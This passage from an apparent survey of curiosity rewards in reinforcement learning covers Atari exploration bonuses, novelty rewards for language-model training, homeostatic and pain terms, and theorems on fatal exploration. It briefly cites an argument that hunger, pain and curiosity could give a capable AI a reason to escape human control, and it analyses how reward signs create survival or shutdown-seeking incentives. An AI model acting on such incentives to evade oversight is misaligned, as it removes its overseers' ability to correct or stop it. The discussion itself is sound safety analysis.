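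Random Network Distillation raised the average score to 8,152, compared with 4,753 for an average human player. The best agent often found 22 rooms and occasionally finished the level. But the same learning algorithm scored 2,497 without the bonus. Better algorithms had already raised scores without any curiosity, because random play occasionally finds the key and a good learner can build on such rare successes. Burda and colleagues also used 1.97 billion frames in most runs, about twenty times as many as the pseudo-count agent needed to score 6,600, so the raw scores can't be used to tell which bonus is better.

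A bonus can also do harm in this game. Burda and colleagues tried one based on errors in predicting the next observation, and the agent scored only 400. It ended up going back and forth between two rooms, another example of the noisy television problem. The game sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random, so an agent near a doorway couldn't predict which room it would be in next.

Even the successful agent had trouble with long-term plans. The level has six doors and four keys, and each key works only once. To reach the end, the agent has to leave two easy doors shut and save keys for the last two. The curiosity reward for saving keys was too small to make up for the points lost by leaving doors shut, so the agent rarely found this strategy.

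By 2019 a program called Go-Explore had scored 400,000 points on *Montezuma's Revenge* by first searching for high-scoring sequences of play and then training a policy to imitate them. The game is no longer an obstacle for AI, so its main use here is to compare curiosity bonuses under equal conditions.

### Curiosity as the only reward

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents trained with Random Network Distillation and no task reward consistently found more than half the rooms, and one run found 21. They also earned points, because the keys that open the way to new rooms are worth points. Their scores didn't stay high, because the agents had no reason to keep picking up the same objects once doing so became repetitive.

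Pathak and colleagues' agent learned to run, jump and kill enemies in *Super Mario Bros.* without any reward from the game. According to Quanta Magazine, it got stuck about halfway through the first level, at a wide gap that takes 15 or 16 actions in an exact order to cross. The agent died there every time, learned to predict its death perfectly and lost all curiosity about going further.

The large 2018 study that put a television in a maze also trained agents with curiosity as their only reward, in many Atari games and other simulated environments. It compared several ways of turning an image into features for the world model to predict. Features from a network with random weights typically worked as well as any others. The study also pointed out that such experiments can indirectly reward the agent for doing the task. If the curiosity rewards stop when the agent dies, the agent learns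 to stay alive, which is a large part of playing well in many games.

Games are a favourable test of curiosity because their designers tend to put new scenes behind the same obstacles that earn points. Homes aren't designed this way, so a robot in a flat could look into every cupboard without making any progress on loading the dishwasher.

### Sixty games instead of one

In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) asked whether bonuses tuned on one hard game help in other games. They gave the same agent, Rainbow, one of four bonuses: two versions of pseudo-counts, Random Network Distillation, or Pathak and colleagues' Intrinsic Curiosity Module. They tuned each bonus on *Montezuma's Revenge* and then trained the agent for 200 million frames on each of 60 Atari games. For comparison, they tested ε-greedy exploration and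 NoisyNets, which adds random noise to the agent's network instead of using a bonus.

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, both versions of pseudo-counts and Random Network Distillation averaged close to 5,000 points, far more than ε-greedy exploration. Random Network Distillation, the newer bonus, did no better than pseudo-counts. On six other games considered hard to explore, the bonuses made no visible difference, except in *Gravitar*, where ε-greedy exploration did better. Across all 60 games, the bonuses raised some scores and lowered others by about as much. NoisyNets gave the most consistent improvement.

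A few scores after 50 million frames show how uneven the effects were:

| Game | ε-greedy | Pseudo-counts (simpler version) | Random Network Distillation | NoisyNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 553 | 2,550 | 2,790 | 2,493 |
| *Gravitar* | 1,148 | 636 | 991 | 904 |
| *Seaquest* | 4,916 | 19,228 | 5,037 | 4,433 |
| *Robotank* | 62 | 5 | 62 | 64 |
| *Chopper Command* | 6,438 | 6,505 | 2,087 | 5,840 or less |
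| *Asterix* | 5,722 | 4,959 | 6,489 | 13,982 |

The exact NoisyNets score in *Chopper Command* was 5,589; the table's entry for it is only an upper bound.

The bonuses had been tuned on a single game, which might explain their poor results elsewhere, so Ali Taïga and colleagues retuned two of them on five other games. Scores rose on those five, but the bonuses still showed no general gain over ε-greedy exploration. Training for a billion frames didn't help on the hard games either, though Random Network Distillation kept improving in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

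They suspect that Rainbow already provides some of the benefit of a bonus. It stores past experience and replays the most instructive parts more often, so it can learn from a rare success without a bonus to lead it back there. Results from the game *Venture* fit this explanation. Burda and colleagues' algorithm scored 0 there without a bonus and 1,859 with one. Rainbow scored about 1,460 after 50 million frames with ε-greedy exploration and 1,435 with Random Network Distillation. Similarly, the bonus stopped helping Sorg and colleagues' bird once it could plan far enough ahead.

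The comparison is a little unfair to Random Network Distillation. Ali Taïga and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that they used only its bonus and left out other techniques from the same paper that greatly affected its final score. But the result is still useful to a designer deciding whether to add a curiosity term, because the bonus itself contributed little across these games.

### Six rewards in generated mazes

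Atari games differ in too many ways to show which curiosity term suits which environment. In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025) generated mazes in which they could vary one feature at a time. Most of the mazes had 100 places, including four rooms of 16 places each. The agents started with no knowledge of the maze, kept a table of where each action had led, and used it to plan for future curiosity reward.

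Four of the six rewards were novelty, surprise, information gain and empowerment. The fifth, the maximum occupancy principle, rewards surprise and variety in the agent's own actions. The sixth, successor-predecessor exploration, gives more reward for reaching places that are hard to reach from most of the maze. The researchers measured how many places an agent found, how accurate its model became and how evenly it spread its visits.

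The best reward depended on the maze:

| Feature of the maze | What did well | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A room that many actions lead into | Novelty, for finding every place | Agents seeking surprise or information try every action, so they keep falling back into the room |
| A room with one-way exits to many places | Surprise and information gain, for an accurate model | Agents seeking novelty avoid going back to test the exits |
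| A room where actions have random results | Rewards other than surprise and maximum occupancy, for even visits | Agents seeking surprise stay in the room |
| Many parallel branches | Surprise and information gain, for finding places and for an accurate model | Agents seeking novelty can miss whole branches |

Over 135 variants, information gain was best for finding places and for model accuracy, and novelty was best for even visits. An agent rewarded for a mixture of the two came close to the best score on all three measures:

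curiosity term = α × information gain + (1 − α) × novelty

This worked with α at 0.5 or 0.75. Gruaz and colleagues then tested how well the agents found a task reward. When the reward was there from the start, or appeared after 2,000 steps at an announced place, information gain did best. When it appeared later without an announcement, novelty did best, because an agent that visits everywhere regularly soon comes across anything new. The mixture with α = 0.75 was nearly optimal in all three cases.

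Empowerment did badly throughout. An agent that doesn't know where its actions lead in an unfamiliar room calculates that it has little control there, so it stays where it has already been. This counts against using empowerment to guide exploration, but not against using it to keep control of a familiar environment.

Surprise and information gain were also easy to confuse. Along the path of an agent that moved at random while learning, the two rewards had a correlation of at least 0.87. But agents rewarded for surprise behaved very differently from agents rewarded for information gain, because the random room kept producing surprise after it stopped providing information gain. A designer who only checks that two curiosity terms give similar scores on recorded data could miss this difference.

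The mixture is a sensible default for small worlds. But the agents had perfect memory and could calculate information gain exactly, and a robot with a camera has neither ability.

### Training on checkable answers

Researchers now also use curiosity terms to train language models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several solutions to a problem, usually in mathematics or programming, and a program checks each one. Training then makes the solutions that passed more likely. The model can learn only from solutions it writes, and few of them pass when the problem is hard, so this is another case of sparse reward.

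A common algorithm, GRPO, scores each solution against the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / spread of rewards in the group

Suppose a model writes six solutions and only one is correct. If a correct solution earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.17 and the standard deviation is 0.37, so the correct solution gets an advantage of about 2.2 and each wrong one about −0.45. If all six are wrong or all six are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Over time, the model also tends to settle on a few ways of solving problems.

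Researchers report two scores. Pass@1 is the chance that a single solution is correct, and pass@16 is the share of problems for which at least one of 16 attempts is correct. A model that uses the same method every time can do well on pass@1, but the other 15 attempts may add little to its pass@16.

Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, add a novelty reward that only correct solutions can earn. A separate model turns each solution into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the reward is

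novelty = 1 − highest similarity to another stored solution to the same problem

A correct solution with a highest similarity of 0.95 gets a novelty reward of 0.05, and one with 0.60 gets 0.40. A wrong solution gets no novelty reward, however original it is. The algorithm multiplies the novelty reward by a weight and adds the result to the advantage. If all six solutions are correct, only novelty separates them.

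When every solution is wrong, *ExTra* instead picks the partial solution that the model wrote with the least uncertainty about each next word, and has the model continue from there. This is closer to the opposite of curiosity, since it favours what the model is already confident about.

On six mathematics benchmarks, a model with 1.7 billion parameters had these average scores:

| Training method | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
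|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.1% | 66.4% |
| GRPO with continued partial solutions | 48.0% | 65.2% |
| GRPO with the novelty reward | 51.1% | 70.6% |
| Both (*ExTra*) | 52.0% | 73.2% |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came from novelty. The full method gained less with a second model, 1.0 point on pass@1 and 2.6 on pass@16. When the weight on novelty was five times the default, pass@1 fell to 41.6%, well below GRPO without any novelty reward. When Hu and colleagues measured novelty by unusual word sequences instead, pass@1 was almost as high but pass@16 was 5 points lower, probably because a model can reword a solution without changing how it solves the problem.

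### When the same idea fails

A novelty reward for correct answers can slightly lower accuracy. Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, added Random Network Distillation to the training of three small models, with the models' internal activity as its input. They gave the bonus only for correct answers, because giving it for all answers made training unstable and encouraged novel nonsense. Average pass@1 on five mathematics benchmarks still fell slightly in all three models, from 45.6% to 45.1%, from 62.6% to 62.2% and from 29.6% to 29.2%.

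The bonus also pushed scores on tests of general knowledge, logic and following instructions below those of the original model. The drops were modest, but Punjwani and Goldblum argue that they should be taken seriously because a reward for correct mathematics doesn't measure the rest of the model's knowledge, so it provides no signal for detecting or repairing such damage during training.

To fix this, they train two copies of the model. The first, the explorer, trains with the bonus and produces varied solutions. A filter keeps only solutions that are correct, complete and free of repetitive loops, then picks the shortest for each problem. The second copy, the student, learns from at most 500 of these solutions per round and then trains on correctness alone. With the same number of training updates as the ordinary method, one round raised the smallest Qwen model's pass@1 to 48.9%, and several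 rounds with several explorers raised it to 51.8%. Training four times as long with the ordinary method raised it to only 47.3%.

It isn't clear why a direct bonus helped in *ExTra* and hurt here. *ExTra* compares a solution with others to the same problem, while Random Network Distillation compares it with everything the explorer has produced. *ExTra* also adds novelty after GRPO has scaled the rewards, and Hu and colleagues argue that adding it earlier distorts the reward for being correct. Baseline results also differ between the papers: DAPO, a modified form of GRPO, did worse than GRPO on pass@16 in Hu and colleagues' experiments but was the strongest ordinary method in Punjwani and Goldblum's. Until someone tests both bonuses in one set-up, as Ali Taïga and colleagues did for Atari, the gains are hard to attribute to the bonus alone.

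Researchers also disagree about which answers should get a bonus. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* describes i-MENTOR, a method that rewards unfamiliar reasoning when the answer is wrong, the reverse of *ExTra*'s rule. The bonus gives the model something to learn from on problems it can't yet solve, but some measures of novelty also give high scores to incoherent text. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists other variants, including bonuses for rarely tried final answers and for unusual internal activity.

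### Varied answers and investigation

All these bonuses make a language model's output more varied. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, argue in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) that this variety isn't curiosity. A language model's weights are fixed once training ends. Raising the randomness of its output, taking the best of many attempts or giving it documents to read changes what it produces, but doesn't improve any model of its environment.

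They reserve the word "curious" for an agent that does four things:

- It predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
- It improves those predictions from what it is currently observing.
- It chooses actions partly for how much they should improve the predictions.
- It keeps the improvement after the original observations have left its context, the text it can currently read.

For open-ended work such as research, they add that the agent must also choose what to investigate.

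One example compares two agents studying a new material. Both produce varied ideas, but only the curious agent chooses its experiments in order to learn. The other thinks up many hypotheses and tests them in any order. The curious agent works out what each hypothesis predicts, runs the experiment that best tells them apart, and uses the result to choose the next one.

By this standard, *CDE* fails the first requirement, since it rewards text to which the model itself gives a low probability. *ExTra*'s novelty reward fails it too, because it compares solutions with each other. Agents that store notes on past failures may satisfy the fourth requirement but usually don't choose actions to improve a prediction. Amayuelas and colleagues name systems that come close, such as WorldLLM, which keeps written hypotheses about its environment, revises them as it acts and seeks out observations that those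 hypotheses predict badly.

A natural objection is that language models learn from their context. An agent that reads an error message predicts the program's behaviour better afterwards, even though its weights haven't changed. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this can meet the first two requirements, but reply that it doesn't by itself make the agent choose informative actions, and that the improvement disappears when the text leaves the context. The first point is persuasive, but lasting memory is harder to defend as a requirement for curiosity, since a person who forgets everything overnight can still be curious during the day.

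The first requirement may also be too strict. Visit counts and Random Network Distillation don't predict how the environment will respond to an action, so the requirement, read literally, excludes the bonuses that did best in *Montezuma's Revenge*. But Gruaz and colleagues' simple agents meet all four requirements when they seek information gain.

Amayuelas and colleagues say that if a system's workings are hidden, we should conclude that nobody has yet shown it to be curious. They propose settling the question with behavioural tests, which would also work on a household robot. An experimenter could offer the robot two cupboards that are equally useful for the task, one whose contents it can already predict and one whose contents it can't. A curious robot should prefer the unfamiliar cupboard, and the preference should disappear when the experimenter removes the curiosity signal.

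## Combining curiosity with pain and pleasure

A robot may be curious about a cupboard while its battery is low and a hot stove is in its way. Its designer can score curiosity, pain and pleasure on one scale and let the agent add them up, or keep them separate and limit how much one can offset another.

### One number for discomfort

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) proposes an agent whose cost module outputs a single number, the agent's level of "discomfort". Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes the module's two parts, the intrinsic cost and the critic. The intrinsic cost scores the discomfort of a state. The designer writes it, and training can't change it. The critic learns to predict future intrinsic costs, much as a value function predicts reward. The agent then searches for the actions with the lowest predicted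 cost.

Excessive force on the body, dangerous heat and low energy raise the number. Standing up, receiving praise and having a full battery lower it, and so does meeting a new situation. LeCun includes curiosity so that the world model trains on a wide variety of situations. With the costs of the current task added, the result is the familiar combined reward with its sign reversed:

discomfort = pain term − pleasure term − β × curiosity term − task reward

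The paper lists these terms but gives no formulas or weights for them. LeCun wants the intrinsic cost module to be unchangeable so that the agent can't drift towards bad behaviour, but he also lets another module, the configurator, adjust it to produce different behaviour at different times. If the configurator learns, the designer fixes the terms but not their relative weights. Steven Byrnes collects the paper's passages on the intrinsic cost module in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He also objects that hunger, pain and curiosity could each give a capable AI a reason to escape human control.

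Unlike an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, the agent in this design has the cost function itself, so it can calculate the cost of an imagined future without acting, as *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) explains. A robot could reject a plan that ends with its hand on the stove even if it has never felt the pain of a burn, but its world model would have to predict that the stove is hot.

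LeCun's later versions rely less on a single sum. Slides by LeCun (2023) still show a module that computes discomfort. LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, presents the 2022 paper as the long-term vision, but the agent now plans to complete a task subject to separate "guardrail" costs for safety. The slides include no curiosity term. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, keep curiosity but use it differently. A hardwired controller receives signals of pain and energy alongside prediction error, learning gain and novelty, and uses them to decide when the agent should explore, plan or act. This is a blueprint, and Dupoux, LeCun and Malik say it needs substantial work before anyone can build it.

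### What the signs do

Minimising a cost is the same as maximising its negative, so it makes no difference whether a designer writes rewards or costs. It does matter whether an ordinary step scores above or below zero, if the agent can bring the task to an end. Suppose the robot gets the same reward c at each of T steps and nothing afterwards:

return = c × (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, a reward of 0.1 per step adds up to 0.96 over 10 steps and 6.3 over 100, so the robot gets more total reward by lasting longer. With −0.1 per step, the totals are −0.96 and −6.3, so it does better by finishing quickly in any way it can.

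*ROSARL* (2023) deliberately uses a negative reward. Its agent crosses a grid that contains lava, and gets 1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for every step, which favours the shortest path. If the goal is fifteen steps away, the lava is two steps away, and falling in ends the task without a further penalty, then walking to the goal has a discounted return of −0.53 and walking into the lava has one of −0.20, so the best policy is to jump in.

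Adding 0.2 to the reward for every step would stop this, but then the agent would have no reason to finish, because it would get 10 points by wandering forever and about 2.3 by walking to the goal. (If the task never ended, the extra 0.2 would raise every policy's return by 20 points and leave their ranking unchanged.) *ROSARL* keeps the negative step reward and has the agent estimate, as it learns, how large the penalty for lava must be.

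Visit bonuses, squared prediction errors, ensemble disagreement and information gain are never negative. A robot that has broken down collects none of them, so each one rewards survival even if the designer wrote no reward for it. Burda and colleagues removed this incentive in a large 2018 study by letting curiosity rewards continue after a "game over". Their agents still learned to avoid dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict well. The effect is stronger when the agent looks further ahead. A steady curiosity reward of 0.1 per step is worth 10 points over the rest of the robot's life at γ = 0.99, but only 1 point at γ = 0.9. The effect also weakens as the flat becomes familiar. If finishing a task ends the episode, a reward that favours survival also gives the agent a reason to delay finishing.

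An agent whose discomfort never fell below zero would have the opposite incentive. If nothing counted after it was switched off, it would do best by being switched off early.

A curiosity term also changes how large a danger penalty has to be. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) treats an unsafe state as one the agent can never leave and where it gets −C at every step. Suppose a bad action leads there H steps later. At best, the agent gets the highest possible reward until then. A safe agent gets at least the lowest possible reward forever. The safe action is therefore always better if

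C > (highest reward − lowest reward)/γᴴ − highest reward

With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and a delay of 100 steps, the penalty C must be more than 1.73. If the designer adds a curiosity term worth up to 0.8 and sets β to 2, the highest reward rises to 2.6 and C must be more than 4.5. Raising β without raising C may therefore break a guarantee that held before. The guarantee also covers only an agent that has found the best policy, not one that is still learning where the danger is.

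### Needs with a set point

A pleasure term that paid the same for every minute of charging would keep the robot at its dock. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define reward for animals in a way that avoids this. Each internal quantity, such as temperature or blood glucose, has a set point. The animal's drive measures how far it is from all of them:

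drive = (Σ |set point − level|ⁿ)^(1/m)

reward = drive before − drive after

The sum runs over the internal quantities, and n and m are constants that set how steeply drive grows. Keramati and Gutkin choose n > m > 1 so that food is worth more to a hungrier animal.

Suppose the robot measures its battery on a scale of 0 to 10 with a set point of 10, and let n = 4 and m = 2. If the battery is its only need, the drive is the square of the shortfall. Charging from 2 to 4 lowers the drive from 64 to 36, a reward of 28. Charging from 7 to 9 gives a reward of only 8, and charging past the set point would give a negative reward. Needs also interact. If the robot's motor is overheated by 8 on a similar scale, charging from 2 to 4 gives a reward of only about 17, because the motor now accounts for half of the drive.

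Besides making the agent impatient, the discount factor keeps later gains from fully cancelling earlier losses. Without it, the intermediate levels cancel and the total reward depends only on where the robot starts and ends. A robot that drained its battery from 10 to 2 would lose 64 points and get all 64 back by recharging. In the same way, an injury that healed completely would not lower the total reward. With γ below 1, the loss counts for more than the later gain, and Keramati and Gutkin prove that the policy with the highest discounted reward also has the smallest discounted deviations from the set points.

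The same reward can teach an agent to act before a need arises. Alcohol lowers body temperature, and animals given daily alcohol injections after a cue gradually learned to counteract the drop. When the cue came without an injection, their temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned the same response because reducing the later temperature drop earned more reward than doing nothing. A robot could learn to charge before a long job in the same way.

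*Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* builds on this reward to study eating. But the reward depends on internal readings, and *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) warns that such signals can become targets in themselves.

A need of this kind is satisfied at its set point and comes back as the robot uses energy, but curiosity has no set point. Once the robot has learned what is in one cupboard, that cupboard gives no more curiosity reward, and the next one gives as much as the first did. In a single unchanging flat, the robot's curiosity would run out only after it had learned everything there was to learn.

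This difference makes the two rewards easier to combine. Suppose exploring an unfamiliar cupboard is worth 10 points after the curiosity reward is multiplied by β. The robot charges when its battery is at 2, because charging is then worth 28 points, and explores when the battery is at 7, because charging is then worth only 8. The designer doesn't have to change β between the two cases. With a drive of this shape, a low battery dampens the robot's curiosity, as hunger does in people.

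### An unknown door

Pain is harder to balance against curiosity when the robot doesn't know where it will be hurt. Suppose it can either collect food, worth 1 point, or open an unknown door. The door offers a curiosity reward of 0.8β and a 10% chance of pain of 10. A robot that knows the risk compares

food = 1

door = 0.8β − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8β − 1

and opens the door when β is more than 2.5. A robot that has never been hurt expects no pain. It values the door at 0.8β and opens it when β is more than 1.25. Between 1.25 and 2.5, the inexperienced robot takes a risk that it would refuse if it knew the odds. At β = 2, each door is really worth 0.6, so the robot gives up 0.4 points on average every time it chooses one over the food. If all the doors are like this, it will be hurt at the tenth door on average.

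Experience can also make the robot too cautious. Suppose it estimates the risk from its own record and gets hurt at the first door. It now expects pain every time, so it won't open another door unless β is more than 13.75. If it stops opening doors, it can't learn that nine in ten are harmless. A robot first hurt at its tenth door would, by luck, estimate the risk correctly.

Besides pain, LeCun's list includes hardwired "instinctive fears", which could help the inexperienced robot. If heat behind a door triggered a fear worth 1 point before the robot opened it, the threshold would be 2.5 from the start. But the designer has to know in advance which signs indicate danger, and a fear of heat wouldn't protect the robot from a loose shelf.

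The calculation so far has treated the curiosity reward as separate from the injury. If the robot is rewarded for surprise, the injury also earns a reward. An injury with a probability of 10% has a surprise of −log₂ 0.1, or 3.3 bits. At β = 3.1, that surprise adds 10.3 points, more than the pain subtracts.

Being unhurt gives only 0.15 bits of surprise, so on average the danger adds 0.47 bits of surprise and 1 point of pain. When β is more than about 2.1, the robot therefore gets more reward from the dangerous door than from an otherwise identical safe one. The rarer the injury, the lower the β at which this happens. With odds of one in a thousand, the average surprise is 0.0114 bits and the average pain is 0.0100 points, so the danger makes the door more attractive even at β = 1. These figures already assume that the robot knows the odds exactly, so learning them doesn't solve the problem.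 An ideal reward for information gain avoids it, because an injury at known odds teaches the robot nothing.

Curiosity about pain may still be useful to a robot. *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trains robots to handle objects without hitting them hard. A penalty for impact serves as pain, but used alone it can discourage a robot from touching objects at all. The method therefore trains five networks to predict the penalty and rewards the robot when their predictions are poor. This reward helps the robot learn which impacts are painful and offsets some of the penalty it receives while learning.

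The method passes surprise through an S-shaped function, because raw surprise would make hard blows acceptable if they were unexpected enough. The designer has to choose the function according to how much pain the robot may suffer to explore or do its task, since the measure of surprise doesn't include a limit.

### Keeping the objectives apart

The agent can make these trades between pain and curiosity because it adds them together. *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* describes a "single currency of reward" as a problem because it lets later gains make up for early losses, even though some damage can't be made up for and an agent that dies collects no later gains.

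Al-Husaini and Rolf, in *Getting Priorities Right*, keep a separate value for each objective. For objective k, the agent estimates the expected return Vₖ, and the designer sets a priority cₖ. Their method, C-MORE, chooses actions that maximise

combined value = −Σ exp(−(Vₖ − cₖ))

Suppose health has a priority of 5 and curiosity has a priority of 0. One plan gives 0 for health and 10 for curiosity, and another gives 5 for health and 2 for curiosity. If the values are simply added, the first plan wins, 10 to 7. C-MORE scores the first at −148.4 and the second at −1.1, so an agent using it would choose the second. Curiosity's part of the score never rises above zero, however large its value becomes, so it can't make up for poor health. Once health reaches 5, the agent gains more by improving whichever objective is lower relative to its priority.

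Al-Husaini and Rolf compared C-MORE with a weighted sum on two grids, of 7 by 7 and 7 by 20 squares. The agent started in an enclosed corner with a few resources. Richer resources lay further away, among squares that did damage. The agent earned the curiosity reward by going to squares it had seldom visited. Energy and health formed a single need in half the tests and separate needs in the others. The table gives the share of time that the running total for a need was clearly negative.

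| Grid and need | Weighted sum | C-MORE |
|---|---|---|
| Small grid, one combined need | 43.8% | 1.1% |
| Small grid, energy | 96.5% | 1.7% |
| Small grid, health | 6.8% | 1.4% |
| Large grid, one combined need | 91.4% | 2.2% |
| Large grid, energy | 96.8% | 9.9% |
| Large grid, health | 57.5% | 2.2% |

C-MORE got these results without exploring less effectively. It found the distant resources faster and more consistently on the small grid, and about as well on the large one.

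The comparison is probably unfair to the weighted sum. The curiosity reward can reach almost 8 points per step, while the best resource on the large grid gave 3 for each need and a move used 0.1 energy. A lower weight on curiosity might have removed much of the difference, and Al-Husaini and Rolf don't report trying a range of weights. But a designer often won't know the right weight before the robot enters a new flat, and C-MORE has the advantage of priorities that define how much of each need is enough. The agents also couldn't die; a negative total meant neglect but didn't stop them.

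Elfwing and Seymour's MaxPain, from *Parallel Reward and Punishment Control in Humans and Robots*, uses two separate learners. One estimates how much reward an action can lead to, and the other estimates how much pain. The policy scales the two estimates and combines them. This differs from subtracting pain from reward because the pain learner predicts the worst case.

If a robot's fall down a staircase causes pain of 10, an ordinary learner assigns no loss to standing two steps from the edge, because it calculates value as if it will choose well at every later step. The pain learner calculates as if it will make the worst choice each time. With γ = 0.9, it assigns the same spot a pain of 10 × 0.9², or 8.1, so the robot starts to avoid the edge before it reaches the top stair. In a grid world and a version of *Mountain Car*, this made early learning faster and much safer.

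The drawback is that a robot may avoid a useful place because something bad could happen there. A kitchen with a stove would get a high pain estimate even if the robot never meant to touch the stove. MaxPain also doesn't specify how to include curiosity. If a designer added it to the reward learner, it wouldn't change the robot's estimate of how badly it might be hurt, but it could still change the decision, because the policy weighs the reward estimate against the pain estimate. *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* suggests a stricter use of a separate punishment system to set a lower bound on losses.

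*Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy* (2024) develops MaxPain further. It sorts the agent's experience into separate stores for the two learners and reports better results for a simulated wheeled robot in a maze. *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) continues this work.

### Lava and ice

Unlike these comparisons, *From Curiosity to Competence* tested what different kinds of curiosity do when a mistake is fatal. Its grid had lava, which kills the agent and ends the episode, and ice, on which the agent slips at random. The agent started in a corner behind a narrow gap between walls and lava. A shortcut to the largest open area crossed the ice, and a longer route avoided the ice. The agents had no pain term and no task reward.

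Over 10,000 steps, an agent rewarded for information gain discovered the most places. But it often risked its life, because it kept returning to ice to learn exactly how it would slip, and sometimes it slipped into lava. An agent rewarded for empowerment never died, but it never left its starting place either.

Adding the two rewards gave a better balance than either alone. This agent explored most of the grid and avoided places it couldn't control as soon as it recognised them, so it discovered more places per death. It was cautious even though nobody had told it that lava was bad. Empowerment is low on ice because the agent's actions there have little effect on where it ends up.

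This is encouraging, but control and safety only partly overlap. A hot stove responds predictably to the robot's actions, so a reward for control over the next step does not discourage the robot from touching it. The phrase "as soon as it had recognised them" also means that the agent had to try the ice first.

The advantage was smaller for Dreamer, which had to learn its world model from images. Its empowerment-driven version explored the starting corner but didn't get through the gap. In a second test, Dreamer agents practised in four kinds of grid with only curiosity or empowerment as reward, and then had to earn a task reward in new layouts. Novelty and information gain prepared them better for predictable grids, while empowerment prepared them better for unpredictable ones. Combinations of these rewards generally did at least as well as the best single reward.

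### Why thorough exploration is fatal

When an agent on the grid died, it started a new episode and kept what it had learned. Much of reinforcement learning theory similarly assumes that an agent can always get from any state to any other, a property called ergodicity. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) drop this assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, and prove that an agent which explores enough to be sure of eventually acting well will end up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself.

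The theorem is about asymptotically optimal agents. In the strong version, the gap between the agent's expected return and the best possible return from its present position must converge to zero over time, with probability 1, in every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. This requirement is weak in that an agent in a trap can meet it by doing as well as anyone could there. It is still demanding, because the agent can't rule out any computable environment in advance.

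Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and Cohen and colleagues make one assumption about the real world, which they call No Heaven, that no course of action leads to nearly maximal reward forever. Under these conditions, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if, after some time, the agent never again gets a recognisable chance of bringing it about with even some small fixed probability. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if its own destruction has become inaccessible. They reason that an agent in the real world that can't find any way to destroy itself must have lost most of its abilities. They point out that even a pen gives a person the capacity for self-destruction, as staff at psychiatric hospitals know.

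The proof shows that such an agent has to try everything again and again. Suppose the robot has pushed its gripper into an electric socket three times and never does so again. There is a computable world that matches everything it has seen, but in which a fourth attempt would bring maximal reward forever. The robot can't tell that world from its own, so it never makes the fourth attempt there either, and it falls short of the best return forever. This contradicts the assumption that it is asymptotically optimal. The same argument applies to a fifth attempt and a sixth, and to every plan a program could carry out in any situation that keeps recurring.

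If each attempt destroys the robot with a probability of at least ε, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.01, this upper bound is about 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000.

A larger pain term doesn't help. Pain lowers the reward for past attempts, but a painful past is as consistent as a pleasant one with the imagined world in which the next attempt leads to heaven. Orseau and colleagues' knowledge-seeking agent avoids traps only after it has worked out where they are. Two of the known asymptotically optimal agents explore by seeking information in the same way, and the theorem applies to both.

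A designer can avoid the theorem's conclusion by giving up the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, with a 50% chance that it never switches. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards averaged over the future, an ideal planner tries the second action at the start, because even a single try is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for the first action. If it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the action will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the planner stops. It may miss a large reward as a result, but it doesn't have to keep testing sockets.

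A household robot with a modest curiosity term that fades also isn't asymptotically optimal in every computable world, so the theorem doesn't imply that it will be destroyed. The result is best read as a limit on what anyone should require of a curious agent. An agent guaranteed to eventually find the best policy in any world would have to try everything, even in a dangerous world.

Cohen and colleagues' own remedy is an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor, who might be a person, choose its actions. The rest of the time, it does whatever it expects will earn the most reward. The more it expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control. Because its initial uncertainty is finite, the amount it expects to learn tends to zero, and so does the probability that it defers. Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee eventually performs at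 least as well as the mentor.

Mentee was tested on a ten-by-ten grid. Dispensers at least five moves from the start gave a reward of 1 three times in four, and falling into a trap gave −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. Averaged over 20 runs, it received more reward than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps.

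That was an easy case, since the mentor knew every trap. Mentee's guarantee also requires a trustworthy mentor, and it doesn't prevent Mentee from destroying itself when it isn't exploring, if it wrongly expects a dangerous action to be rewarding. Cohen and colleagues think it is better to let the mentor veto actions when the mentor can recognise danger as it arises. They prefer Mentee when a mentor would avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because the sequence is complicated and unfamiliar, without being able to say that it is dangerous.

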